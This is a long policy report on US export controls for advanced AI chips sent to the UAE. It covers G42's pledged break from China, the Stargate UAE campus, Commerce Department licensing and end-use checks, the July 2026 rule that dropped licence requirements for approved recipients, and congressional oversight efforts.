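G42 has since built controls for American chips. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called them "the gold standard" in The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). The controls cover physical diversion of hardware and access to the systems, so they may well make it harder for a Chinese customer to reach American chips now. They are not evidence of what G42 removed in 2023 and 2024.

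### Was the pledge credible without a check?

G42 had strong commercial reasons to keep its word. It wanted to build data centres on a scale that only American chips made possible, and losing those chips would have cost it far more than a hidden Huawei cluster would have earned. The break also lost it business. One executive told the CSIS researchers that compliance costs were driving customers to competitors with looser controls. With Brad Smith on G42's board, Microsoft's reputation was also at stake, and G42 had reason to think that American intelligence was watching.

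These are good reasons to believe that most of the Huawei equipment is gone, at least from the buildings that Microsoft uses. They are less persuasive as evidence that G42 kept the rest of its pledge. G42's incentive was to satisfy Washington, which is easier than leaving China if Washington accepts company statements. The Lunate transfer is consistent with that incentive. If the November 2023 date is right, Smith could not have prevented the transfer, because he had not yet joined G42's board. A G42 director also has no evident right to see Lunate's books.

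The incentive could also weaken. Emirati officials repeatedly told the CSIS researchers that America's technological lead was the main reason they were willing to break with China in AI. One government strategist called a complete break across the economy "anathema". When the Bureau of Industry and Security upgraded the UAE's export status in July 2026, it cited the country's defence partnership and its support in the Iran war (*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). If the UAE can get chips because it is a military ally, G42 has less to fear from an awkward discovery in its data centres.

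The US government could still ask for proof when licence-free access for G42 and Core42 comes up for renewal in April 2027. BIS could make renewal depend on the independent audit that Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly accepted in June 2023.

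## What was agreed for the Abu Dhabi campus in 2025, and what has been built?

No report of that audit was public in May 2025, when President Trump travelled to Abu Dhabi to announce a campus about thirty times the size of the data centres G42 was building for Microsoft. The two governments tied the campus to a new framework for cooperation on technology, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership.

Under the terms the U.S. Department of Commerce announced, G42 builds the campus on 10 square miles and several American companies help to operate it. Nuclear, solar and gas plants are to power it. At full size, it could use a quarter as much electricity as the UAE currently does, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

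The computing is for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest operators of cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. From Abu Dhabi they could serve customers within 3,200 kilometres, where nearly half of the world's population lives. Neither government has said publicly who approves the other cloud providers, though G42's Core42 is an obvious candidate for approval. Emirati ministries and banks could still use the campus as customers of these companies.

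### A framework without a public text

The full text of the partnership does not appear to be public. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) is a summary a few paragraphs long. It mentions "joint commitments" to protect critical technologies but doesn't list them. The United States would help to launch the first gigawatt, which had to meet "robust US security standards", and the two governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in America. A working group, due within 30 days, would monitor progress. The Commerce Department released much the same summary, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New US-UAE AI Partnership Will Ensure Protection of Critical Tech, Commerce Says* (2025).

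The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) gives more detail on the UAE's promises. The UAE would align its national security regulations more closely with American ones and prevent the diversion of American technology. It would also invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE. This last promise should be the easiest to check because it compares two quantities, but the governments have not said whether they will compare megawatts, chips or money, and neither has published a tally.

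Two weeks later, the UAE's ambassador in Washington gave the most detailed account of the security terms. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) said that approved Emirati organisations that acquire controlled American technology must follow strict physical and cybersecurity rules, which he called a "Regulated Technology Environment". The rules involve regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments.

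This promise is stronger than anything known from the Microsoft agreement, because it gives both governments a role in the checking. But the ambassador described rules for Emirati buyers, so they would apply to chips that G42 acquires. For hardware that American companies bring in and run, he cited those companies' "direct involvement" as a safeguard in itself. He did not name the auditors, and no audit results appear to be public.

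The working group had met by April 2026. The National (2026), citing a State Department release, reported that the US side acknowledged G42's progress with the environment, which was already operating, and that both sides called it a gold standard. This is better evidence than G42's own word, because American officials presumably looked at something before agreeing to the statement. But they agreed to it during a war in which the UAE was supporting the United States, and praise in a diplomatic release is much weaker evidence than inspection findings.

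G42 has since gone beyond these terms, at least nominally. It is testing a monitoring system that would show American partners in real time which US-made chips are in the UAE and who is using them, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The embassy says the system uses cryptography to track every piece of work on a cluster. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, welcomed it but called it "a voluntary framework". He described it as covering clusters that G42 uses and owns, which would exclude those of American companies. Because the pilot is voluntary, G42 could presumably end it at any time.

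The White House said in May 2025 that the United States and the UAE had signed the agreement. But that autumn, Maccioni reported for Reuters that the deal to build the campus was still not final because of security concerns over the UAE's ties to China. The White House may have meant the general framework, with the terms for the campus still under negotiation.

### How many chips did Washington offer?

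The White House gave no figure for chip imports. The best-known one comes from Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, whose unnamed sources said that Washington could let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, starting in 2025. Press reports that month said that 100,000 of these would go to G42 each year and the rest to American companies with data centres in the country. The reported deal was preliminary, and neither government appears to have confirmed these terms. Reuters later reported that the UAE had also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, a term the official summaries leave out too.

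In *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis expected G42 alone to order hundreds of thousands of AI chips for 2026. Washington moved much more slowly, approving about 35,000 chips for G42 in November 2025, roughly a third of the company's reported annual share.

It is unclear how many chips the UAE had before that approval. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, a G42 investor, put the number at a "couple of thousand", according to Kamel's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*. But TechInformed's *Microsoft, G42 announce 200-megawatt UAE data center expansion* reports that Microsoft had by then installed the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the country. The A100 is an older and much slower chip, so Microsoft may have installed far fewer chips than that, and Al Mubarak may have counted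 only the newest models or only those in Emirati hands. A declaration that gave a number of chips without naming the model would cause the same confusion.

The UAE's ambassador said in May 2026 that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived, but the embassy gives no quantity. Two months later the United States dropped the licence requirement for G42 and other approved entities, so the reported annual figures may no longer be limits.

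### Stargate UAE and its partners

G42 and its five partners launched Stargate UAE a week after the presidents' announcement. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it using Nvidia's GB300 systems, and Cisco provides the network and its security, according to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025) on Mohamed bin Zayed's website. SoftBank, a partner in the original American Stargate venture, also belongs to the group, but the launch statement lists no specific task for it.

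The cluster was the first Stargate site outside the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says the company negotiated the arrangement "in close coordination with the U.S. government". In return, the UAE agreed to invest in the American Stargate sites. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the cluster would let every Emirati government agency and commercial institution connect its data to the most advanced AI models. The Emirati state would therefore be a customer of American companies operating on its territory.

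The partners emphasised inference (running trained models for users) more than training new models. But GB300 chips can do both, and no public term of the deal appears to rule out training at the site.

OpenAI has pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad, and the campus has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase, according to *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, a Bloomberg report by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues from around the start of September 2026. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was making good progress on infrastructure in the UAE and declined to say more. It may still plan to operate the cluster as announced, but a declaration would have to name the operator, and the only detailed public statement of who that is dates from May 2025.

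The other four gigawatts have no confirmed tenants. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. Only Google and Microsoft are hyperscalers. The other three design chips, so parts of the campus might not run on Nvidia hardware. Maccioni reported that Talal Al Kaissi of G42 told a Dubai conference in autumn 2025 that the company was in "deep discussions" with other American hyperscalers about the remaining capacity. None of them appears to have announced a commitment since.

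Microsoft and G42 announced 200 megawatts of new capacity in the UAE. Khazna is to build it, and it is due to start opening before the end of 2026. This project is separate from the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, which has the same builder and is also due in 2026.

### From megawatts to chips

The partners have published the cluster's power but not its number of chips. An outsider can estimate the number from Nvidia's standard unit for the GB300, a cabinet called a rack, which holds 72 chips and draws about 140 kilowatts at full load. That comes to just under 2 kilowatts per chip. If the whole 200 megawatts reached the racks, it would run about 1,430 of them:

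200,000 kW ÷ 140 kW ≈ 1,430 racks

1,430 racks × 72 chips ≈ 103,000 chips

Some of a site's electricity goes to pumps, cooling plant and losses, and cooling takes a lot of power in Abu Dhabi's summer. Data-centre companies often quote only the power available to the computers, but the partners have not said whether the 200 megawatts is that figure or the power for the whole site. If it is for the whole site, and the rest of the site adds a quarter to the racks' own consumption, each rack would need 175 kilowatts and the total would fall to about 82,000 chips.

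| Capacity | Chips if all the power reaches the racks | Chips if cooling and losses add a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 200 megawatts | 103,000 | 82,000 |
| 1 gigawatt | 514,000 | 411,000 |
| 5 gigawatts | 2.6 million | 2.1 million |

The calculation assumes that every rack is a GB300 rack running at full load. This is reasonable for the first phase, for which Nvidia has promised GB300s, but much less so for the full campus, which will take years to fill. Later chips will probably draw more power each, so five gigawatts may supply fewer but faster chips than the table shows.

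These figures are also upper limits, because a hall with power for 103,000 chips may hold far fewer. But the reported allowance of 500,000 chips a year would have been enough to fill about a gigawatt of capacity a year. If Reuters' sources were right, the two governments were discussing chip deliveries on the same scale as the buildings.

### Is the first phase running?

As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have announced that the first 200 megawatts are running. Khazna's latest known target, the fourth quarter of 2026, has not yet passed, but the schedule has slipped at least once. The partners first promised only that the cluster would go live in 2026. In December 2025 Al Mubarak said it would be "in place and ready" in the third quarter. By June the expected date was "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*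 (2026), and around the start of September Khazna told Bloomberg that the cluster was on track for the fourth quarter.

By December 2025 builders had poured more than 100,000 cubic metres of concrete at the campus, and more than 5,000 people were working on the site. According to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, an executive at a state-owned AI company later said that work "never stopped" during the war, and the first 200 megawatts were almost finished by October. But at the end of that month Zanon wrote that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed and that the rest of the campus existed only on paper.

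The embassy says the first 500 megawatts will come online in 2026, two and a half times the figure that everyone else gives. It may be counting other data centres, such as Microsoft's, or it may be wrong.

Part of the uncertainty is about what "running" means. Khazna has to deliver a building with power and cooling. The operators then have to install and test tens of thousands of chips before customers can use them, and these steps could be months apart. An agreement that required states to declare working data centres would have to specify which step counted as the start of operation.

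OpenAI was already serving Emirati customers from chips inside the country by November 2026. That month, the state oil company ADNOC and the Abu Dhabi government signed agreements with OpenAI that rely on computing in the UAE, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026). These agreements don't show whether the campus is open, because the chips could be in another data centre, such as one of Microsoft's.

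In October 2025 G42 expected to complete the rest of the first gigawatt in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). A year later Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026) still gave three years. The same article reports that S&P, the credit-rating agency, forecast that the UAE and Saudi Arabia together would add 2 to 3 gigawatts by 2030. S&P thought projects such as the campus could push the total higher, but if its central forecast is right, the campus is unlikely to reach five gigawatts this decade.

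### What the Iran war changed

Iran kept attacking data centres in the Gulf after striking Amazon's sites in March 2026. In July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon sites in Bahrain after Iran said it had hit them with missiles. Fattah and colleagues report that a spokesman for the Revolutionary Guard called the target "a major information-processing asset of the enemy". Reuters found that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

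No attack on Stargate UAE is publicly known, but Iran has targeted the nearby Al Dhafra Air Base. Zanon reports a new Iranian warning in October, six months after the video that named the cluster as a potential target.

Emirati officials began reviewing the campus soon after the first attacks, according to the six sources for Reuters' September report, who included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. The first phase is likely to stay where it is, with some added protection against air attack, even if the later phases are spread across the country.

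The mountain sites under consideration would hold the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The UAE's mountains are in the north and northeast, in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, so building there would move part of the project out of Abu Dhabi. Other proposals included drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling.

This protection may be fairly cheap compared with the project. Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels and so has a commercial interest, told Bloomberg that features such as perimeter walls and server protection add about 5 to 7 per cent to a data centre's cost. Khaleej Times puts the cost in the UAE at $11 million per megawatt, so the protection would add $550–770 million per gigawatt. The estimate does not cover interceptors or tunnels. Several smaller sites would each need their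 own grid connection, cooling plant and guards.

Spreading the project across smaller sites would also make it less suited to a single enormous training run, unless very fast links joined the sites. Chips training the largest models exchange data constantly, which is easiest when they are close together. Running finished models for customers needs much less data exchange, so a network of smaller sites could still serve the users described in the 2025 announcement.

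The companies that were supposed to fill the campus may hesitate for other reasons. Winston Ma, an AI investor and professor at New York University, told Bloomberg that Gulf projects without long-term commitments from Western hyperscalers risk becoming "high-tech real estate with empty servers". President Trump's threat in November to tax American companies that build data centres abroad must have added to that risk, but Khazna said it had seen no slowdown in demand.

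G42 said work was progressing as planned, but told Reuters that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review". Neither statement is a denial of the redesign. Reuters could not establish how close the Emirati authorities were to a new plan, or how it would affect the cost and schedule. It is also unclear whether the 2025 terms would still apply if the project moved to new locations. The two governments reserved the computing on one campus in Abu Dhabi for American hyperscalers and approved providers. Neither has said whether the same customer rules would apply to a data centre inside a mountain in Fujairah that holds Emirati military data.

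## Do US export controls give Washington a way to inspect the chips?

US export rules will apply to the American chips in the later phases wherever G42 builds them. The rules still bind a buyer after delivery, so BIS can ask to see a chip in Abu Dhabi years after the seller shipped it. But American officials cannot enter a building in the Emirates unless both the company that runs it and the UAE government let them in. Until July 2026 both had a strong reason to agree, because BIS could refuse the next licence, but the July rule removed much of that reason.

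### From application to licence

When a company applies to ship a controlled chip, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers each party's reliability and any available intelligence, according to *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of its regulations that governs licensing. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review any application and have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. A department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. Disputes can go up through three interagency bodies to the president.

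The regulations allow 90 days for the whole process, although time spent on some steps doesn't count toward the limit. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

BIS can also send someone to visit the recipient before it decides on a licence, which it calls a pre-licence check. If the recipient or the host government prevents the visit, BIS takes that into account. Washington may also ask the host government for assurances about how the recipient will use the item, and may reject the application if it does not get them. Refusing hurts a foreign company most at this stage, because it does not yet have the chips.

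A licence covers only the items, uses and parties described in the application. BIS can attach conditions, which the applicant must pass on to the recipient, and it can revoke the licence without notice. For example, a condition could require customer lists or regular reports on where the chips are. BIS doesn't normally publish licences, so the conditions usually become public only if a company describes them.

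Companies must also keep export records for five years. Under its *Producing and inspecting records* rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security may ask anyone in the United States to produce those records for inspection and copying. Officials can therefore question Nvidia, Microsoft or OpenAI without Emirati consent. But the records mostly cover sales and shipments and need not show who has rented a particular chip.

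### End-use checks

An end-use check is a visit to confirm that an exported item is where the exporter said it would be and is being used as declared. In the year to September 2025 BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, 54 before shipment and 1,786 afterwards. Export control officers stationed at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88 per cent of them. BIS has an officer in the UAE, but its published totals don't show how many checks took place there, or whether any were in a data centre.

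A check after shipment starts with specialists who go through shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports to find risky exports. They notify an export control officer, who visits the recipient. The specialists then propose one of three ratings, defined in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). "Favorable" means full compliance, and "unfavorable" means signs of a violation, such as diversion to someone else. "Unverified" means that the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company restricted access. In the last two cases, the specialists are supposed to put the company on a watch list or refer it to investigators, but nobody forces the company to grant access.

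The audit, which covered China and Hong Kong, found that BIS often failed to follow this procedure. Of 642 post-shipment checks approved between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open months or years later. BIS had never carried out 23 of those, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases the specialists had not added a Chinese company with a bad result to the watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the bureau's case system cannot send reminders. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations and added the missing companies to the list or opened investigative leads.

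The UAE ought to be easier to inspect than China, since its government is friendly and the officer lives there. BIS checked about one in every 10,000 exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, but trade volume is less of a problem in the UAE because its AI chips are in a few buildings. One officer could probably visit every large AI data centre in the country within a few weeks, if the operators agreed and the officer knew what to look for.

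The Bureau of Industry and Security's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office, which also found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan. Those positions cover all of the bureau's work, from licensing to criminal investigations. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the bureau sought $239 million for its defence-related work, about twice the 2024 amount, partly to expand enforcement overseas. It has since reported a large increase in enforcement staff without giving a number.

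### What an officer could see in a data centre

The officer would arrive with a list of what the exporter shipped. Counting the racks is easy, but confirming that they hold the right chips is harder, because the 72 chips in a GB300 rack sit under cooling plates and their serial numbers are not visible from the aisle. Staff could pull out a few trays for the officer, or display the serial numbers that the operator's management software reads from the chips. The operator controls that software, so a careful officer would want to compare the display with a random sample of opened trays. Done properly, this would be good evidence that the chips were in the building that day, but not that they were still there a month later. Software that checks a chip's location could help between visits.

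How the chips are used is much harder to see. An officer doing a post-shipment check can watch what a machine tool is making, but a hall of chips looks much the same whether it is serving a bank's customers or simulating a missile. The operator decides whether to hand over the contracts, customer records and job logs that would show the difference. Even these records may not show who owns a customer. If Core42 rented chips to a Singapore firm with a Chinese parent, the officer would need the firm's ownership documents to find out.

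A thorough visit to Stargate UAE would need the agreement of several parties. The UAE government would have to allow an American official to do enforcement work on its territory, Khazna or G42 would have to open the building, and OpenAI and Oracle would have to show their machines and logs. The American companies would find it hard to refuse because BIS can punish them at home. In February 2026, it fined the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials $252 million for exports to a company on a US restricted list. BIS says it works closely with the Emirati authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods, but no published text appears to require those authorities to let its officer into a data centre.

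### The data-centre authorisation of 2024

In October 2024 BIS extended its validated end-user programme to data centres (Federal Register, 2024). Under the programme, BIS approved a trusted foreign recipient once instead of licensing every shipment. The extension would have dealt with several of these problems.

An applicant had to supply a list of current and potential customers, its security plans, its rules on which employees could access the machines, and how much computing each kind of use required. Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State would consider whether the host government had given assurances about the technology and whether the applicant had agreed to on-site reviews by the US government. BIS would set conditions to match the risk. Its examples included letting American officials inspect the site and limiting how much computing the data centre could provide to countries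 of concern.

Once approved, the operator had to report to BIS twice a year. The reports were to include, as appropriate:

- the current inventory of chips and other eligible items;
- when each item arrived and who received it;
- how the operator was using its computing;
- its current customers and what they used the computing for.

This is close to what a state would need for a declaration, except that the operator writes it and only the US government receives it. BIS could also review the records on site. The operator could not move chips to another building in the same country unless BIS had already authorised that building for the same company. BIS could suspend or revoke the status, and that was a believable threat. In September 2025 it revoked older authorisations for chip factories in China, including some owned by South Korean and Taiwanese companies.

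There is no public sign that anyone in the Gulf used the scheme. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it would list each approved data centre and its location in the regulations, and it does not appear to have listed one in the Gulf. It had expected only about ten applications. One guess is that the companies disliked the amount of disclosure. Another is that they were waiting for the new administration, which took office less than four months after the scheme began. Microsoft and G42 got their chips through ordinary licences.

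### The licences for Microsoft, G42 and Humain

Companies often describe these licences in "A100-equivalents", the number of A100s (an Nvidia chip from 2020) that would match the combined speed of a mix of chips. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100 at the arithmetic commonly used for training, and a GB300 is about eight times as fast. The ratio depends on the kind of arithmetic. The export rules use total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it is processing. On that measure a GB300 equals about twelve A100s, because it is especially fast with short numbers.

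Microsoft did not say which ratio it used for its own licences. Depending on the ratio, its second approval could have covered anything from about 5,000 to 7,600 GB300s:

60,400 ÷ 12 ≈ 5,000 chips

60,400 ÷ 8 ≈ 7,600 chips

| Approved | Recipient | Chips | A100-equivalents | Conditions described in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | G42 | Nvidia chips including H100s, according to Semafor's single source | Unknown | None |
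| Under the Biden administration | Microsoft | A100s, H100s and H200s | 21,500 | Cybersecurity, national security and other technology conditions |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | GB300s | 60,400 | "Updated and stringent technology safeguards" |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or the equivalent | About 280,000–420,000 | Security and reporting requirements |
| November 2025 | Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s or the equivalent | About 280,000–420,000 | Security and reporting requirements |

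The Commerce Department announced G42's approval together with one on the same terms for Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. At either ratio, the approval allowed G42 more than three times the total computing power that Microsoft had permission to ship to the UAE. Washington had previously relied mainly on an American company to hold the chips, but with this approval it trusted an Emirati company with many more.

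No one has published the conditions. Microsoft says only that it did substantial work to meet them, and BIS says that its agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia impose "strong security conditions". The reporting requirement in the November licences is the most relevant to inspection, because it may have obliged G42 to tell BIS where its chips were and who was using them, though it may equally have covered only security incidents. Either way, it applied to licensed chips, and eight months later G42 no longer needed a licence.

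### The July 2026 rule

BIS based part of the July rule on a regulation that it had promised to abolish. That regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, was issued in the last days of the Biden administration in January 2025 and, among other things, required a licence to send the most advanced chips to any country. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. According to the law firm Covington, the administration had still not legally rescinded it in July 2026. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that month that the administration no longer planned a replacement.

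BIS still relies on the old text's worldwide requirement to demand licences for the most advanced chips going to the UAE, while the July rule has its own wording for less powerful ones. Another law firm, Miller & Chevalier, reports that BIS planned to formally rescind the old text by the end of September 2026. If BIS does so without restating the UAE requirement, that requirement will lapse.

The July rule also moved the UAE up in the country groups BIS uses to decide how strictly to control exports. It took the UAE out of two groups of countries that face restrictions on goods useful for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons, and put it in group A:5. Recipients in that group can get many sensitive goods without individual licences under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. BIS did not add the UAE to any of the neighbouring groups, which list members of the four international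 export-control regimes, so its favoured status depends on its relations with Washington.

The upgrade alone would have lifted the chip requirement for exports to everyone in the UAE, because BIS was enforcing it only for countries in certain lower groups. Instead, BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted the recipients on a new list.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips | Other sensitive goods under the exception | End date |
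|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence, which BIS intends to review favourably | No | Not applicable |
| State-owned companies, government contractors and everyone else | Licence | No | Not applicable |

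The law firm Steptoe warns exporters that a shipment to the UAE is not automatically licence-free. The final recipient and every end user must be on the list, but purchasers and intermediaries need not be. Khazna, which builds G42's data centres, is not on it. G42's entry names one subsidiary, a cloud company, whereas the American companies' exemption covers all their subsidiaries. Khazna may not need an exemption while it acts only as a landlord, but it would apparently need one to receive chips itself.

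The rule does not mention customers who rent computing time. BIS presumably does not count them as end users of the chips, because otherwise almost no cloud company could use the exemption. The state oil company ADNOC, for example, would need a licence to import its own GB300s but could rent the same chips from Core42 or Microsoft. BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 fits that reading, because it added a separate licence requirement for data centres that provide significant computing to Chinese companies.

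Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser, must decide within 30 days, and BIS must notify the company within five days of the decision. BIS says it will weigh American security interests and the company's compliance record. The rule includes no role for the Defense and Energy Departments, which can review any ordinary licence application. A company could therefore get open-ended access to chips in about half the average time BIS took to process a single licence in 2025.

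It is unclear whether G42 and Core42 can keep their authorisation by becoming American companies. The demand that they do so by 6 April 2027 or reapply appears only in BIS's explanation of the rule. A note in the binding text says that their authorisation "shall automatically expire" on that date unless BIS gives notice, with no exception for a company that has become American. Read literally, the note means that G42 needs BIS to give notice whatever happens in its ownership talks. Covington follows the explanation and treats American status as enough. If the authorisation lapsed, G42 would again need licences for new chips, but nothing in the rule would make it return the ones it already had.

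### What went with the licences

Approved entities no longer file applications for chips, so BIS can no longer use an application to run a pre-licence check, and other departments no longer get to review it. New chips also arrive without licence conditions. BIS estimated that the rule would mean about 50 fewer applications a year and save $950 in paperwork. Those applications are few, but each would have let Washington ask the recipient for customer lists or a visit before the chips left.

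The conditions on chips delivered earlier may also have ended. Under the data-centre authorisation, conditions on delivered goods end once those goods no longer need a licence, although officials can still review the old records. If BIS applies the same rule to ordinary licences, the reporting requirements on G42's 2025 chips may have ended in July 2026, just as the company's chip holdings could start to grow much faster.

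BIS states in the Federal Register that a place on the list does not override its rules on dangerous end uses and end users. An exporter still needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that the chips will train AI models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. Exports to a recipient headquartered in China also need a licence, wherever the recipient is. These rules make diversion illegal and give sellers a reason to investigate their customers, but they do not require anyone to tell BIS what a data centre is doing.

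Export filings give Washington a partial count of the chips. An exporter normally has to report the recipient, type, quantity and value of a shipment this expensive when it leaves the United States. But manufacturers assemble many Nvidia servers in Taiwan and other countries, and a rack that goes straight from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi would not normally produce an American export filing. The 2024 authorisation would have covered this gap by requiring the data centre to report its inventory.

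BIS can still carry out checks after shipment, which do not depend on a licence, but it has less leverage. An "unverified" rating puts a company on a watch list so that officials will look harder at its next licence application, but G42 does not have to apply for one. To put pressure on G42, BIS would have to take it off the approved list, a serious diplomatic step against a company that the UAE's national security adviser chairs. Letting the authorisation expire in April 2027 would be easier because it requires no action.

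Among the other approved recipients, BIS can demand records from the eight American companies in the United States, so it loses less by exempting them. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, have no American headquarters, and their approval has no expiry date. A foreign military is probably the recipient least likely to let an American officer read its job logs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now asks for more information about some chips going to China than about better ones going to G42. Since January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has required a company seeking to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China to certify that the buyer screens its customers, have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips, and list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Stricter terms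 for China make sense because it worries Washington most. But the main worry about G42 was also that Chinese users might reach its chips, and the July rule does not require G42 to submit such a list of remote users.

### The argument over the rule

The Commerce Department's case rests mostly on the UAE being an ally. The department cites the country's support in the Iran war, its more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States and its export-control system, which the department calls a regional leader. It also cites the May 2025 framework and the presence of a Commerce officer in the country. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 adds a wider motive, since it calls for selling American AI technology to every country willing to join an American alliance.

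The approved companies also have much to lose, and BIS has become more willing to punish violations. By its count, civil and criminal penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. The threat of prison may deter more smugglers than a licence condition does. But if the charges are true, the scheme reached billions of dollars before anyone was indicted.

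The rule's published explanation does not cite the results of any inspection in the UAE. Critics have more to say about G42's own record, including the warnings from Commerce's career staff, the intelligence that Senator Warren cited, and the lack of any public audit of its break with China. They can also cite the inspector general's findings, because the July rule makes BIS rely more on checks after shipment, and the auditors found BIS neglecting its own procedures for those checks.

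The critics are right about G42 and the Emirati agencies, at least on inspection. Their case is weaker for the American companies, which Washington can question without a licence. BIS could have met much of the criticism without delaying any chips by keeping the licence-free access but requiring approved entities to submit the inventory and customer reports it had designed in 2024. It could still make those reports a condition of renewal for G42 in April 2027. Outsiders had no formal chance to suggest this before the rule took effect, because the law exempts export-control rules from the usual public-comment requirement.

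## What can the US Congress learn about the arrangements, and can it stop them?

Congress never voted on the Microsoft–G42 agreement or the 2025 framework, and no law required it to. It also had no formal say before the July 2026 rule took effect. It can still cancel the rule, but President Trump could veto the attempt. Members have also struggled to find out what the US and UAE governments agreed. They have been writing to the executive branch about G42 since January 2024, and few of the replies, if there were any, are public.

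### What the House committees asked in 2024

Mike Gallagher wrote the earliest of the main letters as chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2024). On 3 January 2024 he asked Raimondo to consider putting G42 and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods and often cannot get one. He also asked for a detailed explanation by 2 February for any company that BIS decided not to list.

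No reply from Raimondo appears to be public. BIS does not seem to have listed G42, and Microsoft announced its investment three months after Gallagher's letter. The letter may still have had some effect, because a listing would have cut G42 off from the chips it wanted, and in February its chief executive said the company had sold its Chinese investments. But G42 had begun its break with China before Gallagher wrote, so it is hard to say how much difference the letter made.

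In July 2024 Gallagher's successor, John Moolenaar, and Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. In their letter (House Select Committee on China, 2024), they asked for an official intelligence assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party, army and government. They wanted to see the results before any technology, services or research went to G42, and to be briefed on the safeguards before the Microsoft deal entered its second phase.

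The two chairmen complained that the partnership was advancing "without Congressional consultation", although Microsoft says it consulted members of both parties. The chairmen mentioned "numerous productive conversations with Microsoft", so their complaint was presumably about the administration. They may have learned more about the deal from the company than from the officials who approved it.

Neither an assessment nor a reply from Sullivan appears to be public, though officials may have briefed the committees in secret. Later that year Washington let Microsoft send advanced chips to the UAE under an ordinary export licence, which the chairmen had no power to hold up. McCaul also told Raimondo in another letter that her department had not answered earlier requests to explain how it enforced export controls, according to Air Freight News' *GOP prods Raimondo on export-control files, citing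 China concern*.

### What Democrats asked in 2026

The main letters about the July 2026 rule came from Democrats, who were in the minority in both chambers. They got their fullest public answer from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing four days after the rule took effect. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, asked him about contacts with the Trump family and its cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial. Kessler said he had not discussed chips for the UAE with either, the Hindustan Times reports, and called the rule "one of the most significant achievements of the administration". Kamlager-Dove later wrote that he did not say whether his superior, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, had held such conversations.

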